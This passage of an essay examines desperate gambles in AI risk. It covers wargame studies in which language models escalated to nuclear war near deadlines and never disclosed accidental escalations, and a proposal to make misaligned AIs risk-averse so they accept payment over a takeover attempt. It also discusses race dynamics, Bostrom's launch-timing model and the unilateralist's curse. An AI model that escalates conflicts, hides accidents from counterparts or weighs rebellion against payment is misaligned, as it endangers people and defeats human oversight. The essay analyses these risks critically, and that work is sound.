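All-out nuclear war happened three times, always in games with a deadline. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a game in which it feared that its opponent was about to strike first. Payne writes that the other two cases came from the accident rule, which escalated GPT-5.2's choices of an expanded nuclear campaign in one case and a final nuclear warning in the other. According to some of the paper's footnotes, however, GPT-5.2 chose all-out war itself, and several other figures differ between the text and the appendices. Accidental escalations occurred in 18 of the 21 games. The models were invited to consider telling their opponents about these accidents, but none did so explicitly, and the opponents generally read them as deliberate aggression.

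This evidence is suggestive, but the game's rules explain much of it. A higher step of escalation gained more territory, and in a game with a deadline a narrow loss counted the same as a heavy one, so a losing model had a strong incentive to escalate on the last turns and none to concede. Civilian deaths did not count against the winner. The models were playing human leaders described in detail in their instructions, not fighting for their own survival. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and that he cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the story in which it appeared. All three models have newer successors.

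When GPT-5.2 played itself without a deadline, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, although one was slowly losing territory.

An earlier experiment suggests that being behind does not always make models bolder, though it did in a sports scenario. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (Payne, 2025) gave five models a series of choices between a safe option, a moderate risk and a large risk, all with the same average result. When a sports team was 15 points behind, the models chose the riskiest tactic 85.6% of the time, compared with 0.8% when the scores were level. Yet at best, that tactic could prevent 2 more points of deficit, which would not have come close to winning the game. The models seem to have followed the story of a team with nothing to lose without checking whether the gamble could work.

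The other results were weaker or went the opposite way. In a border dispute described as a loss, the models matched the other side's military moves 74.8% of the time instead of negotiating, compared with 32.5% when the same dispute was described as an opportunity. They never escalated further. In a career choice, they became more cautious when they faced a loss. When Payne removed the stories and left only the numbers, the effect disappeared. How a model behaves when it is losing therefore seems to depend a lot on how the situation is described, which makes it hard to predict what a much more capable system would do in a real war.

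### Training AI systems to avoid risk

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems so that each extra dollar matters less to them than the last. Such an AI would prefer a guaranteed $40 to a 50% chance of $100. The training is meant to make misaligned AIs prefer a small, reliable payment to a risky attempt to take over the world.

In the main example, the value an AI places on holding *w* dollars is 1 − *e*<sup>−0.01*w*</sup>, so $100 is worth 0.63, $400 is worth 0.98, and owning the universe is worth just under 1. Suppose the AI thinks that a rebellion has a 50% chance of success, and that people have a 51% chance of keeping a promise to pay it. A promise of about $394 is then enough to keep it loyal, or roughly 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year. An AI that was 10,000 times less averse to risk would need about $3.94 million. An AI that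 was indifferent to risk would need more than half the universe.

Forethought applies the formula to rebellion, but it can also describe a war between AIs. An AI that already held $394 and would lose it all if an attack failed would attack only if it were more than 98% sure of winning. If AIs were like this, people would have less to fear from a war, and anyone hoping to gamble on one would be less likely to get it.

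Even a very cautious AI that expects to be deleted would gamble on a 5% chance of survival, unless it had a peace offer that it believed. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that the winner will honour a deal, a deal worth about $70 is enough to make it give up the gamble. If it puts that chance at 4%, no deal is large enough. Cautious AIs could therefore make peace for very little, but only if they trust each other a little. Fazal's buffer states died because the rivals around them lacked that kind of trust.

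The approach has other limits. Forethought recognises that an AI nearly certain of success will rebel anyway, and an AI nearly certain to win a war would likewise fight it. Developers also can't make an AI as cautious as they like, because an overly cautious one would rather steal $10 with 99% certainty than have a 51% chance of $394. Nobody yet knows whether training can reliably produce this caution in very capable systems, though Forethought is cautiously optimistic because even a rough version would help.

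Competition may discourage developers from building restrained AI. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was the most restrained of the three models and lost every game against the other two, because they learned to exploit its restraint. A company or government that expected its AI to face rivals would therefore have a reason to want a bolder one.

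## Who would decide to gamble, and who would bear the loss?

The insolvent bank's owners accept a bet that loses money on average because the deposit insurer pays if it fails. People who gamble on a war between AI systems have no insurer, so they would bear the whole loss themselves. Bank owners without limited liability would be in the same position, and they would turn the bet down.

The threshold reasoning can still hold. The hungry bird on a winter evening stakes its own life, and it is right to take risks if it would otherwise starve. The same would be true of a species that was certain to die out, but only if it really was certain. The bank's owners had nothing to lose even though the bank still held 98 of other people's money, whereas humanity would have nothing to lose only if nobody had anything to lose.

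The decision would fall to whoever could set powerful AI systems against each other, probably a company, a government or a small group, rather than to humanity as a whole. Each has its own threshold for what counts as winning or losing.

### A company, a government and a small group

Suppose a company is behind in the race to build advanced AI and expects to be worthless if a rival gets there first. With proper safety testing, it has a 5% chance of taking the lead. If it skips the tests, that chance rises to 20%, but there is also a 2% chance that it releases a system that kills everyone. That 2% risk amounts to 160 million expected deaths. The company's owners could die too, so they are less protected than a bank's shareholders, but they would get most of the gain and bear a tiny share of the harm.

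The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares AI companies to a taxi driver who wants to jump a canal bridge as it opens. The jump would save five minutes but have a 1% chance of killing the driver, the passenger and two of the passenger's family. The driver at least asks the passenger, who would refuse. Writing just before OpenAI released its GPT-5 model, Häggström points out that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he might be risking.

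The fact that GPT-5 did not end the world doesn't settle whether OpenAI was entitled to take that risk by releasing it. In 1945, physicists tested the first atomic bomb without having completely ruled out that it would ignite the atmosphere, though they thought this very unlikely. Häggström wants companies to show that the risk is small before they release a system. He thinks their present tests can't do this, partly because a system capable of deceiving its testers could pass.

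The heads of these companies know about the danger. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, put the risk at 10–25% in 2023. Häggström suggests several reasons why they carry on, including commercial pressure and confidence that their own engineers can manage it. Each company also thinks the world will be safer if it wins. OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI later distrusted OpenAI. Many company heads also believe that if they don't build the technology, somebody else will. That belief leads to gambling for resurrection, because it makes the safe course look like certain defeat. It is also partly self-fulfilling, since each company's haste gives the others a reason to hurry.

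The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction for the sake of AI's benefits, a figure he calls his "Faust parameter". Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately, because the risks accumulate. If every release carried a 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

A government that is losing a race may treat coming second as defeat. Suppose playing safe gives it a 20% chance of finishing first and an 80% chance of finishing second. Rushing gives it a 50% chance of finishing first, a 40% chance of finishing second and a 10% chance that everyone dies. If finishing first is worth 1 and extinction 0, the better choice depends on how much finishing second is worth.

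| Who is judging | Value of finishing second | Play safe | Rush |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leader who would fall from power | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| A citizen who could live with it | 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Someone in a third country who doesn't mind who wins | 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The leader has a strong reason to rush, as Germany's rulers did in 1917. The citizen would slightly prefer to play safe, and the person in the third country gains nothing from the race but faces a 10% chance of dying from it. Häggström says that people who cite China as a reason to hurry tend to forget that China's leaders are unlikely to be more eager than America's to destroy the world.

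A small group convinced that humanity is doomed may be entirely unselfish. Its members would die with everybody else, and they care about human survival. They are dangerous because they may be wrong about the doom. In the earlier figures, AI conflict was worth 0.065 and a unified order 0.05, so a group that sees no chance of preventing a takeover should prefer the war. If there is a 20% chance of preventing it, playing safe is worth 0.24, and choosing war would destroy nearly three-quarters of humanity's prospects.

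### Surgery on eight billion patients

Admiral Nagano defended Japan's gamble in 1941 by comparing it to a dangerous operation on a sick patient. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a similar comparison in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where the gamble is to build a superintelligence that might turn out to be aligned. About 170,000 people die every day, and without a medical breakthrough nearly everyone now alive will die within decades, so a dangerous step might lengthen the average life.

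Bostrom supposes that people have 40 years left on average. An aligned superintelligence might cure ageing and keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch has a chance *x* of killing everyone immediately, it lengthens the average life when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

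Waiting makes a launch safer, but people die in the meantime. In one version of the model, each year of life counts 3% less than the one before, an immediate launch has a 50% chance of killing everyone, and safety research cuts that risk by a tenth every year. According to Bostrom's tables, the best time to launch would be after about 11 years, when the risk would still be about 15%. If life after a successful launch were twice as good as life now, the best wait would be under 7 years, and the remaining risk would be about 25%.

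These results count only people who are alive today. Someone with 40 years left can lose at most 40 years. If humanity dies out, everyone who would have lived later loses too, but the calculation leaves out their losses, just as the shareholders' calculation leaves out the insurer's losses. So future generations would bear losses from a gamble they didn't choose.

Including future people changes the answer enormously. About 62 million people would die during a year's delay. If every death counts the same and only today's eight billion people matter, the delay is worthwhile when it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. (This leaves out the extra centuries that survivors might gain, which would raise the figure.) Häggström cites an older and deliberately conservative estimate by Bostrom that 10<sup>16</sup> people could still live on Earth. If those people count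 too, lowering the risk by six chances in a billion is enough. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues against using such sums to justify slowing AI down. Häggström also avoids them, because he thinks the threat to people alive now is reason enough to stop.

Bostrom notes that *x* can also stand for the share of people who die. In his model, killing 97% of people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years would therefore be equivalent to a 97% chance that everyone dies. Few people would accept that trade, and a 97% chance of extinction is even worse for anyone who wants humanity to continue. Bostrom does not recommend running such a risk. He writes that the models alone do not support any particular policy, and that a badly designed pause could also do harm.

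In his 2026 reply, *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom ignores future people, most of what living people actually want, and the question of consent. He expects that if most people were asked what risk of universal death they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, they would find the question crazy. An online critic likewise complained that the surgery comparison in Bostrom's paper leaves out the patient's own preferences. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the paper's ethical framework all things considered, but that it might be one part of a better view. A second critic objected that such a framework should not guide society's decisions, and that choosing it settles the answer in advance. Bostrom pointed out that governments give little weight to people who don't exist yet. The second critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being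 indifferent to extinction, which seems right.

The surgery comparison is weakest on consent. A surgeon asks the patient, but an AI launch would put all eight billion people at risk, including those who would rather wait. By Bostrom's reckoning, old, sick and poor people should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, point out that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to put their families in danger for a possible cure.

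If every person had a veto, almost no large project could go ahead. Häggström accepts this and asks instead for the support of a solid majority of the world's population. A plan to start a war between AI systems could hardly meet even that standard, because a public debate long enough to win over a majority would warn the AI systems. The planners would have to act in secret, on behalf of people they could not consult.

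### Why one mistaken group is enough

Suppose that the gamble is a bad one and that ten groups could each start the war alone. Each group studies the question honestly and independently, and has a 10% chance of wrongly judging the gamble good. The chance that at least one starts the war is then 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 65%. With fifty groups it would be 99.5%. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. It doesn't require anybody to be reckless, because one honest mistake is enough to start the war and the other groups can't undo it.

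Requiring several groups to agree removes most of the danger, and gives up very little if the gamble is good. The table assumes that each group also has a 90% chance of recognising a good gamble.

| Groups that must agree | Chance of acting if the gamble is bad | Chance of acting if the gamble is good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 65% | almost 100% |
| 2 of 10 | 26% | almost 100% |
| 3 of 10 | 7% | almost 100% |
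| 6 of 10 | 0.015% | 99.8% |

The protection depends on the groups making separate mistakes. If all ten relied on the same argument, they would all be right or wrong together, and the chance of a bad decision would be 10% however many had to agree. People who expect doom from AI often read the same few writers, so the chance of a majority vote going wrong is probably much nearer 10% than 0.015%.

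A group that can't arrange a vote can still learn from what others have decided. Suppose the gamble is as likely to be good as bad before anyone studies it, and one group's favourable judgement raises the chance that it is good to 90%. If a second, equally careful group rejects the gamble, the chance falls back to 50%, and if a third does too, it falls to 10%. Another group's silence is evidence only if that group actually considered the plan.

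### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

A single group can make a similar mistake when it compares many plans. Suppose it considers ten, each of which would really give people a 5% chance of recovery. The group's estimates are right on average, but they have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If it picks the plan with the highest estimate, it will probably pick one it has overestimated, and that estimate will average about 9.6%. With a hundred plans, the highest estimate would average about 12.5%. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimizer's curse.

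If playing safe offered a 7% chance of recovery, none of the ten plans would be worth trying, but there would be a more than 90% chance that at least one of them looked better than playing safe.

The remedy is to mark down estimates that stand out, especially when they are unreliable. If the plans' real chances have a standard deviation of only 1 point and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 3, a plan that seems to offer 10% should be expected to offer about 5.5%. A group that followed this rule would usually stay with the 7%.

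Desperate people are especially exposed to this error because, after dismissing the familiar options, they turn to stranger ones whose prospects are harder to estimate. A war between AI systems has no past cases to check an estimate against, so its apparent advantage should be heavily discounted. The two curses also compound each other, since the group most likely to act is the one that most overrates its plan.

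### Advice for people who expect to lose

In 2022, people worried about AI argued about how to behave when defeat seems likely. On 1 April, Yudkowsky announced in a post that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had a new strategy, "death with dignity". Within two weeks, Jeffrey Ladish, another writer on AI risk, replied with *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. Ladish took Yudkowsky to be saying that humanity was very likely doomed but that people should still try to increase the log odds of survival. The post could have been an April Fools' joke, but Ladish had heard Yudkowsky say much the same on other days.

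Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and log odds are their logarithm. Doubling the odds adds the same amount to the log odds wherever it starts, whether the chance of survival rises from 0.1% to 0.2% or from 33% to 50%. Yudkowsky wanted a goal that could keep people working when any improvement in the chance of survival still rounded to zero, and he called each small gain in log odds dignity. Log odds rank any two plans in the same order as probability does, so using them affects morale but gives no extra reason to gamble.

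Ladish agreed with the strategy but found the name depressing, since "dying with dignity" usually means accepting death. He preferred to borrow from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, where an "out" is a card that could still win a losing game. A player who is far behind should stop trying to limit the damage, work out which cards could still win, and play as if one of them will come, even if that is unlikely. For AI, Ladish thought this might mean spending most of one's time looking for outs, such as new approaches to alignment, talented researchers or policies that would allow more time.

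Playing to one's outs sounds like gambling for resurrection, and Ladish anticipated the worry that it would encourage violent or crazy schemes. He answered that most such plans are "really dumb and unlikely to work", for reasons Yudkowsky had given in his post. Ladish also warned against betting everything on one clever scheme. One reader thought Yudkowsky was worried that frightened people turn to extreme measures, which destroy the trust they need to cooperate and don't solve the problem.

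The most persuasive objection to Ladish came from a reader who noted that *Magic* players know their outs and people facing AI do not. A plan that looks like an out may not be one, and the outs people can see may be a small part of all there are. A reckless plan can look rational because its supporters have assumed, without noticing, that nobody has found or will find another way. Suppose a group sees only one out, with a 5% chance of success, and the outs it can't see offer another 10% in total. If the group's plan works only by destroying those other outs, the group cuts humanity's chances from 15% to 5% while believing it has raised them from zero.

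Another reader observed that one of the outs may be that the next few turns go less badly than expected, in which case ordinary careful play is best. Germany had such an out in January 1917, because Russia was about to collapse, though German leaders did not foresee it.

Ladish accepted that finding outs is very hard and said he didn't currently know of any. He thought the larger problem was that too few people were trying to make good plans, and he mentioned a leading alignment researcher who had been discouraged by Yudkowsky's constant pessimism. The reader replied that a plan that does enormous damage is much easier to devise than one that solves the problem, so a few people drawing the wrong lesson would be enough to outweigh many who drew the right one. Ladish answered that people attracted to destructive plans tend to carry them out badly, like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that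 released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. That is only partly reassuring, since the cult still killed more than a dozen people, and capable AI systems could make up for an attacker's incompetence.

Yudkowsky has since argued more directly against gambling. In the online supplement to their 2025 book, he and Soares call it "madness" to build superintelligence for the sake of the dying while accepting that it would probably kill everyone. They compare this to jumping off a cliff because the mountain air is uncomfortable. They would rather speed up medical research with narrower AI tools and preserve the brains of people who die before a cure arrives. Their argument applies equally to starting a war between AI systems when there may be another way to avoid a bleak future. It will not persuade someone who is sure there is no other way, and Ladish's advice to such a person was to start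 looking for ways out before acting on the closest substitute.
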